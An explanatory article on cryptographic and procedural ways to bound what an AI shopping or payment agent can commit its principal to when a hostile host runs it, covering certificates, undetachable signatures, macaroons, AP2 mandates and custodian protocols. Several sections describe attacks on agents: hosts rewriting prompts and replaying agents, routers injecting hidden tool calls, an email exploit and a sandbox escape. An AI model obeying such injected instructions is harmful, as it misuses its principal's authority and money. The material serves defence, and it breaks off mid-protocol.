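# Limiting what an AI agent can commit its principal to when it runs on an untrusted host

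## The problem: an agent that can bind its principal while another party runs it

In computer security, the problem of delegated authority on an untrusted host arises when a person or firm gives a program the power to buy, sign, send or pay on its behalf, and the program runs on a machine that someone else controls. Today the program is often an AI agent, which is software built around a large language model that works through a task in several steps, calls outside services (its "tools") and acts on the results, with little human review between steps. If the machine's owner is dishonest, or an intruder has taken over the machine, that party could misuse the agent's authority. Cryptography and careful procedure can prevent some of the resulting harm, but not all.

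Researchers first studied the problem in the 1990s for mobile agents, which are programs that travel from computer to computer, run on each one and return with their results. In their 2003 survey, *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle explain that these agents were attractive because comparing prices site by site took shoppers a lot of time, and mobile devices had slow, expensive connections and were offline for much of the day. An agent that could pay on the spot would not have to return to the shopper before each purchase.

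In 1997 Bennet Yee, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, illustrated the problem with an air-fare agent. In his account on *Home Sweet Home*, his university web page, a traveller going from San Diego to Washington, D.C., sends an agent to the airlines' servers to find the cheapest fare that fits his timetable and seat preferences. One airline's server, flybynight.com, recognises the agent's code and "brainwashes" it. The server rewrites the agent's memory of which airlines it has visited and the prices it found, so the agent ends up recommending flybynight.com. In this version the agent only recommends a fare, so the traveller can still reject it. If the agent can also buy the ticket, the airline can make the sale without the traveller's approval.

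The purchase involves four parties. The principal is the traveller, whom the purchase binds. The agent is the program that acts for him. The host is the machine that runs the agent, together with whoever controls that machine. The relying party is whoever acts on the agent's commitment, such as the bank that pays or the ticket office that issues the ticket. One company may fill two of these roles. For example, flybynight.com hosts the agent and also sells the ticket, so it profits from a choice made on its own machine.

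Suppose the traveller has set a limit of $500 and an honest search would find a fare of $320. (The figures are illustrative; Yee gives none.) A bank that checks the limit can refuse to pay for a $900 ticket. Overcharging is harder to prevent when the fare is between $320 and $500, because it is within the limit.

### What a hash, a signature and a certificate do

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Anyone can compute it. Changing one character of the message gives a different hash, and for the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to find two messages that have the same hash.

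A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer uses the private key to turn a message *m* into a signature *s*, and anyone can use the public key to check that *s* belongs to *m*. In practice, the signer usually signs the hash of *m*, which is shorter. It is infeasible to make a valid signature on a new message without the private key, so nobody can reuse a signature on "pay United $320" for "pay flybynight.com $480".

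A certificate is a signed statement about a public key. It may tie the key to a named person or add conditions, for instance that the key is valid only for air tickets under $500 and only until Friday.

A valid signature shows that someone applied the private key to the message, but not that the key's owner wanted it signed. Claessens and colleagues point out that a signature on the agent's code likewise identifies the owner but does not establish that the owner meant to send the agent to this host at this moment.

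These tools already deal with part of Yee's example. Each airline can sign its quote together with a hash of the quotes gathered so far and the name of the next host on the route. If flybynight.com then alters United's $320 quote, the signature no longer matches. Claessens and colleagues describe several schemes of this kind, some of which turned out to have flaws, and explain that even a sound one protects only the record of the offers and not the purchase. To buy a ticket, the agent has to use a private key, and its host can read whatever the agent can read while it runs. Encrypting the private key doesn't solve this, because the agent would then need a decryption key, which the host could also read.

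### What the host controls

In 1998, Fritz Hohl listed what a malicious host can do to an agent, and Claessens and colleagues adopt his list. The host can observe and change the agent's code, data and control flow. It can also pose as a different host, refuse to run the agent, listen to its exchanges with other agents, and return false results from its operating system calls. Because the host supplies the time, an expiry date that only the agent checks gives no protection.

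The host can also run the agent more than once. It saves a copy of the agent's state, lets the agent finish, looks at the result, then restores the copy and tries again with different inputs. With an AI agent, the host may not need to change the inputs, because a language model's output is usually partly random and the same input can produce a different answer each time.

According to Claessens and colleagues, no defence can prevent these attacks as such; it can only make them useless or detectable. They compare this with network encryption, which makes traffic unintelligible to eavesdroppers but does not stop them from listening.

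The modern description is close to the old one. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who controls the cloud's hypervisor (the software that runs its virtual machines), operating system, network, storage and scheduler. This attacker can read and change unprotected memory, delay or reorder the agent's work, and replay or forge messages.

AI agents add a model and its prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a vendor runs the model and the agent's operator controls the prompts, the tools and the machinery around them. A dishonest host can therefore change what the agent does without tampering with the model. It can change "find the cheapest fare" to "prefer flybynight.com" before sending the request, send the request to another model, or replace the answer with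 its own.

Records kept on the machine don't settle what happened either. In *ClawGuard*, Gan, Wu and colleagues (2026) list ways to alter an agent's sequence of actions: add a step, skip one (such as a validation check), swap or reorder steps, or keep a step but change its arguments. An attacker who controls the operating system can then forge or suppress the logs that would have revealed the change. Because they have little trust in the software on the machine, they propose measuring its radio emissions from outside.

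### How a hostile host differs from prompt injection

Much current work on agent security concerns a weaker attacker. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats them as instructions to follow. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites the EchoLeak flaw of 2025, which let a single malicious email make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

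*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) represents an agent's tool calls as *y* = *F*(*q*, *C*), where *q* is the user's request and *C* is the outside material the agent has gathered. The user is trusted, the agent *F* is "honest but vulnerable", and the attacker contributes to *C*. A hostile host can also rewrite *q*, choose all of *C*, replace *F*, run it as often as it likes, and substitute another output for *y*. Threat models for prompt injection often exclude hostile hosts. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), for example, assumes that no attacker can compromise the trusted computing base, the hardware and software on which every other protection depends.

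An API router falls between the two. It passes requests from agents to model vendors, often to save money or to let one agent use several models. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the vendor, so it can read the full text of every exchange. The agent cannot tell the vendor's reply from a substitute.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested what a dishonest router could do to four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious samples and delivered them in four ways. The crudest replaced the model's whole reply. A subtler one inserted a harmful tool call and rewrote the accompanying explanation to match, so that a person reading along would notice nothing odd. Without added safeguards, none of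 the agents stopped any of the injections. The experiment did not measure how common dishonest routers are, but the paper cites a measurement by Liu and colleagues of 428 routers, of which 9 injected malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials that passed through them.

| What the attacker can reach | Prompt injection | Dishonest router | Hostile host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code and memory | No direct access | Only what the agent sends to the model | Reads and changes all of it |
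| Keys and passwords | Those the agent can be tricked into leaking | Those that appear in the traffic | All that the agent holds |
| Outside material the agent reads | Some of it | Whatever passes on its way to the model | All of it |
| Prompt and model replies | Indirect influence | Reads and rewrites | Reads and rewrites |
| Clock and network | None | The link to the model | Both |
| Running the agent again | No | Can replay calls to the model | Yes, from any saved state |

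A defence against one attacker may do nothing about the other. Training a model to ignore planted instructions does not help if the host can swap the model out. Conversely, Forough and colleagues note that hardware which shields an agent from the machine's operator does not stop a prompt-injected agent from giving data away through its own tool calls. A check by the relying party on the finished commitment works against both attackers because it does not depend on how the commitment came about.

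### Where AI agents meet untrusted hosts now

The most common case is the rented cloud machine. Bodea and colleagues call the cloud the dominant way to deploy agents. A principal who runs an agent on a rented machine still depends on whoever administers the hardware. The worry is a rogue insider or an intruder with the operator's privileges, rather than the cloud company itself. Forough and colleagues describe a possible attack, rather than an observed one, in which a compromised operator copies conversation histories or silently changes the results that tools return.

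The principal hands over more when using a third-party agent platform. Bodea and colleagues name Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, Databricks and Amazon as providers of agents as a service. The agent's supplier may add its own prompts or model adjustments, and other firms may supply the model and the tools. A dishonest platform that writes the agent's instructions can misdirect the agent without breaking into any system.

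There is less evidence about marketplaces. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) considers a marketplace controlled by an attacker and finds that the buyer's agent accepts what such services send it without cryptographically checking its integrity. But the agent in that paper runs outside the marketplace, and the threat model excludes full compromise of the platform. A marketplace that also ran the buyer's agent would, like Yee's airline, have an interest in the sale and control over the buyer's side of it.

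The host can also be the principal's own computer, after someone else has broken into it. The security firm Hudson Rock found a real infection in which malware copied the files of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. The stolen files included a token for the assistant's gateway, the program through which other software reaches it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the thief also got the cryptographic keys OpenClaw uses to pair devices and to sign, and could have posed as the victim's client in requests to the gateway. The malware was apparently looking for ordinary passwords and copied the agent's files by accident.

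An attacker can also take control of the running agent, which goes further than stealing files. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, describes a flaw in OpenClaw that a security researcher discovered. After a single click on a link to a malicious web page, an outsider could change the agent's configuration, escape its sandbox (the enclosure meant to confine it) and run code on the machine.

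### Three aims, and four views on how to reach them

"Protecting the agent" can mean three things, and a tool that achieves one of them may leave the others untouched.

One aim is to keep the private key, the traveller's card number and perhaps the $500 limit secret from the host. But secrecy alone does not prevent misuse. Claessens and colleagues consider a signing function encrypted so that the host cannot extract the key. Unless something else restricts the function, the host can still use it to produce a valid signature on any message.

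Correct execution is a different aim, which requires the host to run the program it received on the inputs it claims to have used. Claessens and colleagues warn that methods for checking execution do not stop a host from running the agent several times with different inputs. Forough and colleagues observe that protective hardware will also faithfully execute an agent whose goal is wrong or whose instructions are poor.

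The remaining aim is to limit what the agent can commit its principal to. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use "grant" for the part of a user's authority that passes to an agent under stated conditions, and they distinguish it from the tools the agent can call. Claessens and colleagues compare the agent to a child whose parents send it to the shop with a small purse holding little more than the shopping will cost, rather than a credit card. The purse limits the loss even if the child is robbed or badly advised, but it does not affect whether the child shops well.

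There are four broad approaches to protecting the principal. The first is to sign the limits into the agent's authority, so that a host which takes everything the agent carries still cannot make a valid commitment outside them. The second is to keep the power to commit away from any single host, either by leaving the key with a custodian elsewhere that uses it only for authorised operations or by splitting the power into shares held on several machines. The third is to protect the agent's execution from the machine's owner, chiefly with secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a processor. Supporters of the fourth expect some hosts to cheat anyway, so they focus on capping the loss, tracing who caused it and reversing the payment.

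## First view: sign the limits into the agent's authority

Supporters of the first view accept that a host can take the agent's signing key, and they try to make the stolen key of little use by signing the principal's limits into the agent's authority. *A pragmatic alternative to undetachable signatures* (Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson, 2002) describes two ways to protect an agent from its host, increasing the trust people can place in the agent's results or reducing the powers the agent receives, and proposes a method of the second kind.

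The case for doing so is largely practical. The traveller sets a limit of $500 once, on a device he trusts, and can then go offline. The host needs no special hardware, and the traveller needs no other server of his own to be running when the agent buys the ticket. The bank or merchant enforces the limit, and it has to decide whether to accept a payment anyway. If flybynight.com copies everything the agent carries, it can charge the traveller up to $500 for a ticket, but it cannot sell him a $900 fare or sign a loan in his name. (Relying parties must also stop it from using the same authority again and again, which takes more than a signature.)

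Cryptographers have attached limits to signatures either by building the limits into the signature arithmetic or by giving the agent a separate key and a certificate that states the limits.

### Undetachable signatures

Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin introduced the undetachable signature in 1998, when many researchers doubted that an agent could keep a signing key secret without tamper-resistant hardware. They combined a signing function that the host can run but not read with a function that writes the message, so that the host could not use the signing function to sign arbitrary messages.

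In the notation of Claessens and colleagues, *s* is the traveller's signing function and *f* is the function that writes the message. The host supplies the input *x*, for example an offer of a seat at $320. The output *f*(*x*) could be a purchase order that contains both the offer and the traveller's limits. The agent carries *f* and a combined function:

*f*signed(*x*) = *s*(*f*(*x*))

The host can use these to produce an order and a matching signature for any offer. It must not be able to extract *s* from the combination and sign an order that *f* did not produce, such as one without the $500 limit. The name "undetachable" refers to this requirement.

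The requirement is hard to meet. Borselius and colleagues report that Sander and Tschudin's own construction proved insecure. In 2000 Kotzanikolaou, Burmester and Chrissikopoulos published a version based on RSA, a widely used signature method. Borselius and colleagues thought it appeared sound, but advised some care because it was new.

### The RSA version, worked with small numbers

An RSA signer chooses two large prime numbers, publishes their product *n* and an exponent *e*, and keeps a matching exponent *d* private. To sign a number *m*, the signer computes *s* = *m*ᵈ mod *n*, the remainder when *m*ᵈ is divided by *n*. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that *s*ᵉ mod *n* equals *m*.

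In this bare form, RSA lets anyone derive new signatures from an existing one without the private key. If *s* is a valid signature on *m*, then *s*² is a valid signature on *m*², *s*³ is one on *m*³, and so on. This is usually considered a weakness, and signers normally remove it by hashing and padding the message first. Kotzanikolaou and his co-authors use it to let the host extend the principal's signature on the limits to cover the host's bid as well.

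The scheme works as follows.

1. The principal computes *h* = hash(customer, requirements). The requirements might read "one ticket from San Diego to Washington, at most $500".
2. The principal computes *k* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*, which is an RSA signature on *h*. The agent carries *h* and *k*, while *d* stays at home.
3. The host computes *x* = hash(server, customer, bid), so *x* stands for its offer.
4. The agent, running on the host, computes the message *h*ˣ mod *n* and the signature *k*ˣ mod *n*.
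5. The relying party recomputes *h* and *x* from the written requirements and the bid, and checks that (*k*ˣ)ᵉ = *h*ˣ mod *n*.

The check succeeds because *k*ˣ equals *h*ᵈˣ, and raising that to the power *e* cancels *d*, which leaves *h*ˣ.

Suppose *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and the traveller's requirements hash to *h* = 5. He computes *k* = 5⁷ mod 33 = 14 and sends the agent out with 5 and 14. The airline's bid hashes to *x* = 4. The message is 5⁴ mod 33 = 31, and the signature is 14⁴ mod 33 = 4. To check the signature, the bank computes 4³ mod 33 = 64 mod 33 = 31. This matches the message, so the signature is valid.

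Suppose instead that the airline wants to raise the limit to $5,000, and that the altered requirements hash to 7. It now needs a new *k*, equal to 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. The traveller could compute this because he knows that *d* is 7. The airline has only 14 to work with, and no power of 14 leaves a remainder of 28. (The numbers are for illustration only. Anyone can factor 33 and work out *d*, whereas a real *n* has hundreds of digits.)

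The arithmetic therefore ties the traveller's requirements to every signature the host can make, but it does not test whether the bid meets them. The 4 in the example could be the hash of a $320 bid or a $900 bid, and the bank's calculation would come out the same, because the equation does not compare the price with the $500 limit. Someone has to compare the bid with the requirements and refuse the sale if they conflict. If flybynight.com is both host and seller, another party, such as the bank, has to do this before the money moves.

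Another design from 1998, X-Cash, had the bank make the comparison by running a program. As Claessens and colleagues describe it, the user signs a small piece of code that takes a bid and returns the amount she would pay for it. A traveller's code might return $500 for a direct flight and $350 for one with a stop. The merchant sends its bid and the signed code to the user's bank. The bank checks that enough money is left and that the sale complies with a signed policy, then runs the code and pays the amount it returns. This allows much finer limits than a single ceiling, but the merchant can also run the code on many bids and submit the most profitable one.

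### Delegation certificates

To provide the same protection, Borselius and colleagues designed a method that works with any ordinary signature scheme. The principal prepares the agent in four steps.

1. The principal generates a new key pair that only this agent will use.
2. The principal writes a certificate for the agent's public key and signs it with his own private key. The certificate includes a string *R*, which states when the agent's key may be used, and marks the key as an agent's key. It expires soon after it is issued.
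3. The agent receives its private key, this certificate, and the principal's own certificate, which a certification authority has signed.
4. The principal sends the agent to the host over a secure channel, so that outsiders cannot copy the key on the way.

When the agent buys something, it signs the order with its own key and sends it to the merchant with both certificates. The merchant verifies the principal's certificate with the authority's public key and decides whether to deal with this principal. It then verifies the agent's certificate with the principal's public key, checks whether the transaction complies with *R*, and finally verifies the agent's signature on the order.

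A hostile host can copy the agent's private key and sign anything with it, including an order for a $900 ticket. The signature on that order is mathematically valid but useless, because the only evidence that the key can sign for the traveller is a certificate that limits orders to $500. With the RSA scheme, the host cannot even produce a signature that leaves out the limits. Borselius and colleagues still consider the two designs' guarantees very similar, which seems right, since both designs fail if the relying party doesn't check the order against the limits.

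Claessens and colleagues credit Romão and da Silva with a similar idea, "proxy certificates", in 1999, and trace limited delegation in other areas of security back to at least 1993. Romão and da Silva relied partly on the certificate expiring before the host could extract the key from the agent, and included the written constraints in case the host extracted it sooner. A host that runs the agent can read its memory immediately, so it is safer to rely on the constraints.

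Borselius and colleagues also compared the work that each scheme requires, assuming RSA signatures in both.

| Who does the work | Delegation certificate | RSA undetachable signature |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Generates a key pair and makes one signature | Two exponentiations, each about as costly as a signature |
| Agent | One signature, possibly with a short key | Two exponentiations with a full-size key |
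| Relying party | Verifies two certificates and one signature | Verifies one certificate and performs two exponentiations |

With a certificate, the relying party does about the same amount of work, the agent does less, and the principal does more, because generating an RSA key pair takes much longer than signing. The principal can generate keys in advance, however. To save more time, Borselius and colleagues suggested agent keys of only 512 bits, reasoning that nobody could factor one before the certificate expired. That advice is out of date, because rented computers can now factor such a key within hours. Slow key generation, the main drawback of certificates, is also no longer a problem in newer systems. They use elliptic-curve signatures, whose short keys a phone can generate almost instantly.

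Another advantage of certificates, not shown in the table, was that merchants already had software to verify them. But certificates left open the difficult question of what to put in *R*. Borselius and colleagues say little about this beyond that all parties must agree on the form of *R* and that it can either spell out the rules or point to a published policy. Later designs differ from theirs mostly in what *R* contains and who must read it.

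*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from ChainIT, a company that sells payment authorisation, lists many things a principal may want to limit. ChainIT's record of an agent's authority covers the permitted purpose, the counterparties, the kinds of transaction and payment system, the value of each payment and of all payments together, the dates, the point at which a person must approve, and whether the agent may delegate further. The company argues for such a record on the grounds that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside the purpose it was given.

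### Capability tokens

A capability token is a credential that gives whoever holds it permission to do certain things. The holder can add restrictions but not remove them. The best-known modern design is the macaroon, which researchers at Google and two universities published in 2014.

Macaroons use a keyed hash, a function that combines a text with a secret key to give a short tag. Nobody can compute the tag without the key or work backwards from the tag to the key. Suppose that a payment service holds the secret key *K*. It builds a token for the traveller in a chain:

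*t*₀ = hash(*K*, "traveller's account")

*t*₁ = hash(*t*₀, "at most $500")

*t*₂ = hash(*t*₁, "expires Friday")

The agent receives the three texts and the last tag, *t*₂. When someone presents the token, the service starts from *K*, repeats the three calculations, and compares the result with *t*₂. It then checks that the payment satisfies each condition.

Anyone who holds the token can add a condition such as "air travel only" by using *t*₂ as the key for another hash, so an agent can give a helper a narrower token without first asking the service. The host cannot delete "at most $500", because it would have to rebuild the chain from *t*₀, which the agent never carried.

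This scheme is simple, but only a party with *K* can check a macaroon. That suits a service that checks the tokens it issues, but is less suitable for the traveller, who wants to buy from airlines that have never dealt with him. With a signed certificate, any of them can check his limits using public keys alone. Anyone who copies a basic macaroon can also use it.

*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) combines the two ideas in a signed certificate that agents can narrow. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards. This one is an individual's proposal and has not become a standard.

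An envelope has three blocks. The mandate block lists permitted actions, such as "read", "book" and "pay". It can also state a purpose, such as "Travel booking on behalf of principal", but only for people who read the audit log. The purpose restricts the agent only if the listed actions and constraints express it. The constraints block limits the permitted actions. The draft's example, which resembles Yee's traveller, allows at most 500 US dollars per transaction, two travel sites and ten actions an hour. The validity block sets start and end times, eight hours apart in the example.

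The draft addresses a weakness in the older certificates. A merchant in 2002 that did not understand part of *R* might have ignored that part, and so allowed the agent more authority than the principal had granted. Kroehl's rules require a relying party to reject an envelope containing any constraint that the party cannot evaluate, unless the issuer has marked that constraint as optional.

Kroehl allows only three kinds of test for detailed limits on individual transactions. Each checks whether a value equals a given text, appears on a list, or is a whole number within a range. X-Cash, by contrast, let the user write any program. Kroehl's reason is that two relying parties must always reach the same result from the same envelope and transaction, and can be sure of this only if the limits are not a program. A traveller could still set a maximum price, but could not say "pay $150 more for a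 direct flight" in a single rule and would have to write a separate permission for each case.

An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent by issuing a second envelope. The second envelope must not add actions, raise a spending cap, add to a list of permitted sites, or apply outside the original dates. In a macaroon, the chain of hashes enforces these limits. In Kroehl's design, the relying party must fetch the original envelope, compare the two, and refuse if it can't tell whether the new one is narrower.

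A stolen envelope is harder to use than a stolen basic macaroon. The relying party sends the agent a fresh random value, and the agent must sign it with the key that the envelope names. A thief who has copied only the envelope can't produce this signature. A hostile host also has the key and can sign, so only the limits restrain it, as with the 2002 certificates.

Speed no longer seems to be an obstacle to checks of this kind. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) cites a token design by Prakash for agents that call tools and delegate to one another. Prakash found that each verification added less than a millisecond.

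### A current mandate, field by field

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to shopping by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the other parties must check its work with deterministic code rather than a language model.

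In AP2, a user who will be away at the time of purchase signs "open" mandates beforehand. An open mandate contains the agent's public key and the limits, and serves the same purpose as the 2002 delegation certificate. When the agent finds something to buy, it uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. The relying parties receive both and check that the closed mandate satisfies the open one.

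There are two mandates of each kind, one for checkout and one for payment. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent buys. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, and to the card network if there is one. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

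AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives a complete example of an open checkout mandate, for a pair of trainers.

| Field | Value in the example | Who checks it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| `vct` (type and version) | `mandate.checkout.open.1` | The merchant, which must match the text exactly |
| `checkout.line_items` | One "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", women's size 9 | The merchant, against the items and quantities in the basket |
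| `checkout.allowed_merchants` | "Demo Merchant" | The merchant, which must find itself on the list |
| `cnf` (the agent's key) | An elliptic-curve public key | The merchant, which uses it to verify the agent's signature on the closed mandate |
| `iat` (time of issue) | 28 April 2026, shortly after 2 a.m. UTC | The merchant, as part of verifying the mandate |
| `exp` (expiry) | One hour later | The merchant, as part of verifying the mandate |
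| Signature on the whole | Made with a key labelled `agent-provider-key-1` | The merchant, using the signer's public key |

In the example, the agent signs the closed mandate 19 seconds after the user's mandate was issued. The closed mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which lists the trainers at $199. If the merchant later changes the price or the item, the hash no longer matches.

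The merchant does the checking in every row, and the mandate contains no maximum price. AP2 defines only two limits for an open checkout mandate, one on the items and one on the merchants. If Demo Merchant had charged $1,990 for the trainers, the purchase would still have satisfied this mandate. The price limit belongs in the open payment mandate, which can set a range for the amount, a total budget, a list of permitted payees, and the cards or accounts the agent may use. The credential provider and the network check those limits before they release a payment credential. The merchant's payment processor then checks that the credential is meant for this purchase.

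This division matters when the merchant is also the host. If flybynight.com both runs the traveller's agent and sells him the ticket, it decides whether it is on the list of permitted merchants. The checkout mandate gives the traveller little protection at that point, although it may help him in a later dispute. The payment mandate still protects him if an independent credential provider checks it. But AP2 lets one company fill several roles, and specifically allows a merchant to be a credential provider. The card network or bank might then be the only outsider left to check the limits before the traveller pays.

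A second weak point is the moment when the user signs. The shopping agent drafts the open mandates, so a hostile host can draft one with a ceiling of $5,000, which the traveller might approve. AP2 guards against this with a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code that shows the user the limits and obtains his consent before anything is signed. The host must not control that screen. Yet AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to provide the screen as well, and even to sign the mandates with its own key instead of the user's, as the label in the last row of the table suggests. If that company is the hostile host, it can write whatever limits it wants. The traveller is safe from it only if he approves and signs the limits on a device it does not control, such as his own phone.

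The older names for AP2's mandates still cause confusion. Press coverage of the first version described "intent", "cart" and "payment" mandates, according to the documentation for FARIGATE, a system that verifies agent payments. Version 0.2 replaced these with the open and closed mandates described here.

### Hiding the limits with zero-knowledge proofs

So far, the relying party has had to read the limits to check them, and revealing them can cost the principal money. An airline that learns of a $500 ceiling has a reason to quote $480 for a seat it would have sold for $320.

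An open mandate in AP2 can hold hashes in place of the permitted items and merchants, and the agent reveals only the entries that a given merchant needs. Demo Merchant can confirm that it is on the list without learning which of its competitors are. But a party that must compare a price with a ceiling still has to see the ceiling.

A zero-knowledge proof can avoid that. It lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The traveller's agent could prove that a fare is within the traveller's limit without revealing the limit.

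Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández set out how such a proof could authorise an agent's request. They separate a public statement *x* from private data *w*, which they call the witness. The verifier sees *x*, which contains the agent's public identifier, hashes of the request and its circumstances, the name of the policy that applies, a number used only once, and a time. The witness contains the agent's secret key, the request and circumstances in full, and private attributes, which could include the $500 limit. The prover uses both to compute a proof π:

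π = Prove(*x*, *w*)

The proof shows that the prover knows a *w* for which the secret key belongs to the public identifier, the full request matches its hash, the full circumstances match their hash, and the policy is satisfied. If the policy is "the fare does not exceed the limit", the verifier learns that a $480 fare is acceptable but not whether the limit is $500 or $5,000.

The proof must also show that the limit came from the principal. Otherwise a dishonest prover could put a false limit of $5,000 into the witness and prove that $900 is below it. To prevent this, the principal can sign the limit, and the policy can require a valid signature on it. The prover then shows that the signature is valid without revealing the limit.

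None of this hides the limit from the host. The prover needs the whole witness to compute the proof, and when the agent is the prover, its host can read the witness from memory. If flybynight.com runs the agent, it learns that the ceiling is $500 before it makes an offer. It also gets the agent's secret key, so it can produce proofs for any number of other purchases that satisfy the policy. A zero-knowledge proof is therefore much less useful to a traveller whose agent runs on the airline's own server than to one whose agent runs on an honest host and buys from airlines he distrusts.

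Encrypting the calculation may not help either. Claessens and colleagues cite a 2001 argument by Algesheimer and others that if a host can see the result of a hidden program, it can rerun the program with different inputs and learn how it behaves. A host that can see whether a proof succeeds could try a fare of $512, then $256, then $384, and so on. It would need about ten attempts to find a limit between $1 and $1,024 to the nearest dollar.

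The method is also at an early stage. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's proof of concept covers selected parts of their model, and they left the check on the request's circumstances for later work. They also warn that a valid proof shows that a request satisfied the policy, but not that the machine then carried out that request and no other. To keep both the limit and the key from the host, the principal would need to have the proof computed on a different machine.

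## Second view: keep the power to commit away from any single host

The second view starts by moving the agent's signing key to a different machine. Its supporters argue that a host cannot misuse authority it never holds. Under the first view, flybynight.com gets the key and can use it for anything the limits allow. If the key is elsewhere, flybynight.com can only request a signature, and whoever holds the key can refuse.

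People usually let an agent do one thing by giving it a password, token or key that also works for many others. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authorization by exposure". Its example is a coding agent with a token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A prompt injection could make the agent publish code, and anyone who gets the token can keep using the account afterwards. The paper cites an audit by Chen and colleagues of 17,022 "skills" (add-ons for AI agents), which found that 520 leaked credentials in ways an attacker could exploit. Even without such a leak, a hostile host can copy the token from the agent's memory.

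To keep the key away from the host, the principal can either have the agent propose a transaction for something outside the host to carry out, or require several hosts to agree before a transaction is valid.

### Travelling agents that only collect offers

*Mobile Agents for Secure Electronic Transactions* (Kotzanikolaou, Katsirelos and Chrissikopoulos, 1999) describes an early design of the first sort. A buyer comparing *n* shops uses a "master" agent, which stays on the buyer's own computer, and *n* other agents, which each travel to one shop. A purchase goes as follows.

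1. The buyer gives the master agent a key pair and signs a statement that it represents him.
2. The master agent asks each shop for a permission token, which is a signed pass with an expiry time.
3. Each travelling agent takes a token, the buyer's certificate and his shopping requirements to one shop.
4. The shop checks the token, runs the agent, and gives it a signed purchase contract that only the master agent can decrypt.
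5. The master agent discards unsigned contracts and ranks the rest, for example by delivery time. The buyer picks one and pays the shop himself.

Kotzanikolaou and colleagues conclude that a shop has no motive to tamper with a travelling agent, because the agent carries no signing key, no means of payment and no offers from rival shops. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the agent does carry the buyer's requirements, which may reveal his price ceiling. In 2001, Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson pointed out in *On Mobile Agent Based Transactions in Moderately Hostile Environments* that the agent can travel without the price ceiling.

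A shop can also destroy the agent or refuse to run it. The master agent then uses the offers that came back, and it can avoid that shop in future because it knows which shop each agent visited. A single agent that visits the shops in turn is more fragile, because one hostile shop can end the whole trip or, as in Yee's example, alter the offers the agent collected earlier.

This approach is safer, but the buyer has to be present to pay. Claessens and colleagues think this is often acceptable, because many tasks need a payment only at the end, which the user can make in the ordinary way. When a request for money may come at any stage, they see a stronger case for agents that can pay.

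Borselius and colleagues proposed a variation for a buyer who is offline at that point. He sends his agent to a host he trusts to be neutral between the sellers. This host sends out smaller agents to collect bids, compares the bids and commits to the best one. It can use a limited signing function of the kind described under the first view, so it doesn't need the buyer's main private key. Borselius and colleagues acknowledged that a buyer with a good connection could ask each server for its bid directly.

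They also found an attack on the version in which one agent visits every seller and each seller encrypts its bid for the neutral host. Flybynight.com detains the agent and sends a decoy along the same route. The decoy has the same requirements but names flybynight.com as the host to report back to. The rival sellers therefore encrypt their bids for flybynight.com, which reads them, slightly undercuts the best one and lets the real agent go. Sending a separate agent to each seller prevents this attack.

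### SUDP: a custodian that spends the secret on request

Yu and colleagues designed the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) for AI agents. The protocol has three roles and lets the agent prepare a payment but not make it.

- The requester is the agent, together with every component that its output can influence. On an untrusted host, the requester has to include the whole host.
- The authorizer decides whether an operation may go ahead. This is usually a person with a phone, although another agent can fill the role.
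- The custodian holds the secret and uses it only for operations that the authorizer has approved.

The aim is to keep "reusable authority" from the requester. Yu and colleagues define this as the ability to cause more than one operation at an outside service by holding either the secret or something derived from it that the service accepts. A card number gives its holder this ability, but permission to pay United $320 once does not.

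To buy his ticket using SUDP, the traveller first sets up a passkey on his phone. A passkey is a signing key that stays in protected hardware and works only after a check such as a fingerprint. The custodian encrypts his payment credential, then encrypts the decryption key with a "wrapping key" that only the passkey can regenerate. The custodian then erases the wrapping key, so a thief who copies its files cannot decrypt the credential.

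Each purchase then takes five steps.

1. The agent sends the custodian a proposed operation, *o*. It states the action, the credential to use, details such as the payee and price, who may carry it out, when it expires and how many times it may run.
2. The custodian generates a random value *r*, which works once and expires within minutes. It sends *o* and *r* to the phone.
3. The phone displays *o*. If the traveller approves, the phone computes β = hash(label, *r*, hash(*o*)), where the label is a fixed text that marks the signature's purpose. The passkey signs β and, in the same action, regenerates the wrapping key.
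4. The phone sends the custodian a "grant", which contains *o*, *r*, the signature and the wrapping key. The phone encrypts the grant for the custodian, so even the agent's host can relay it without reading it.
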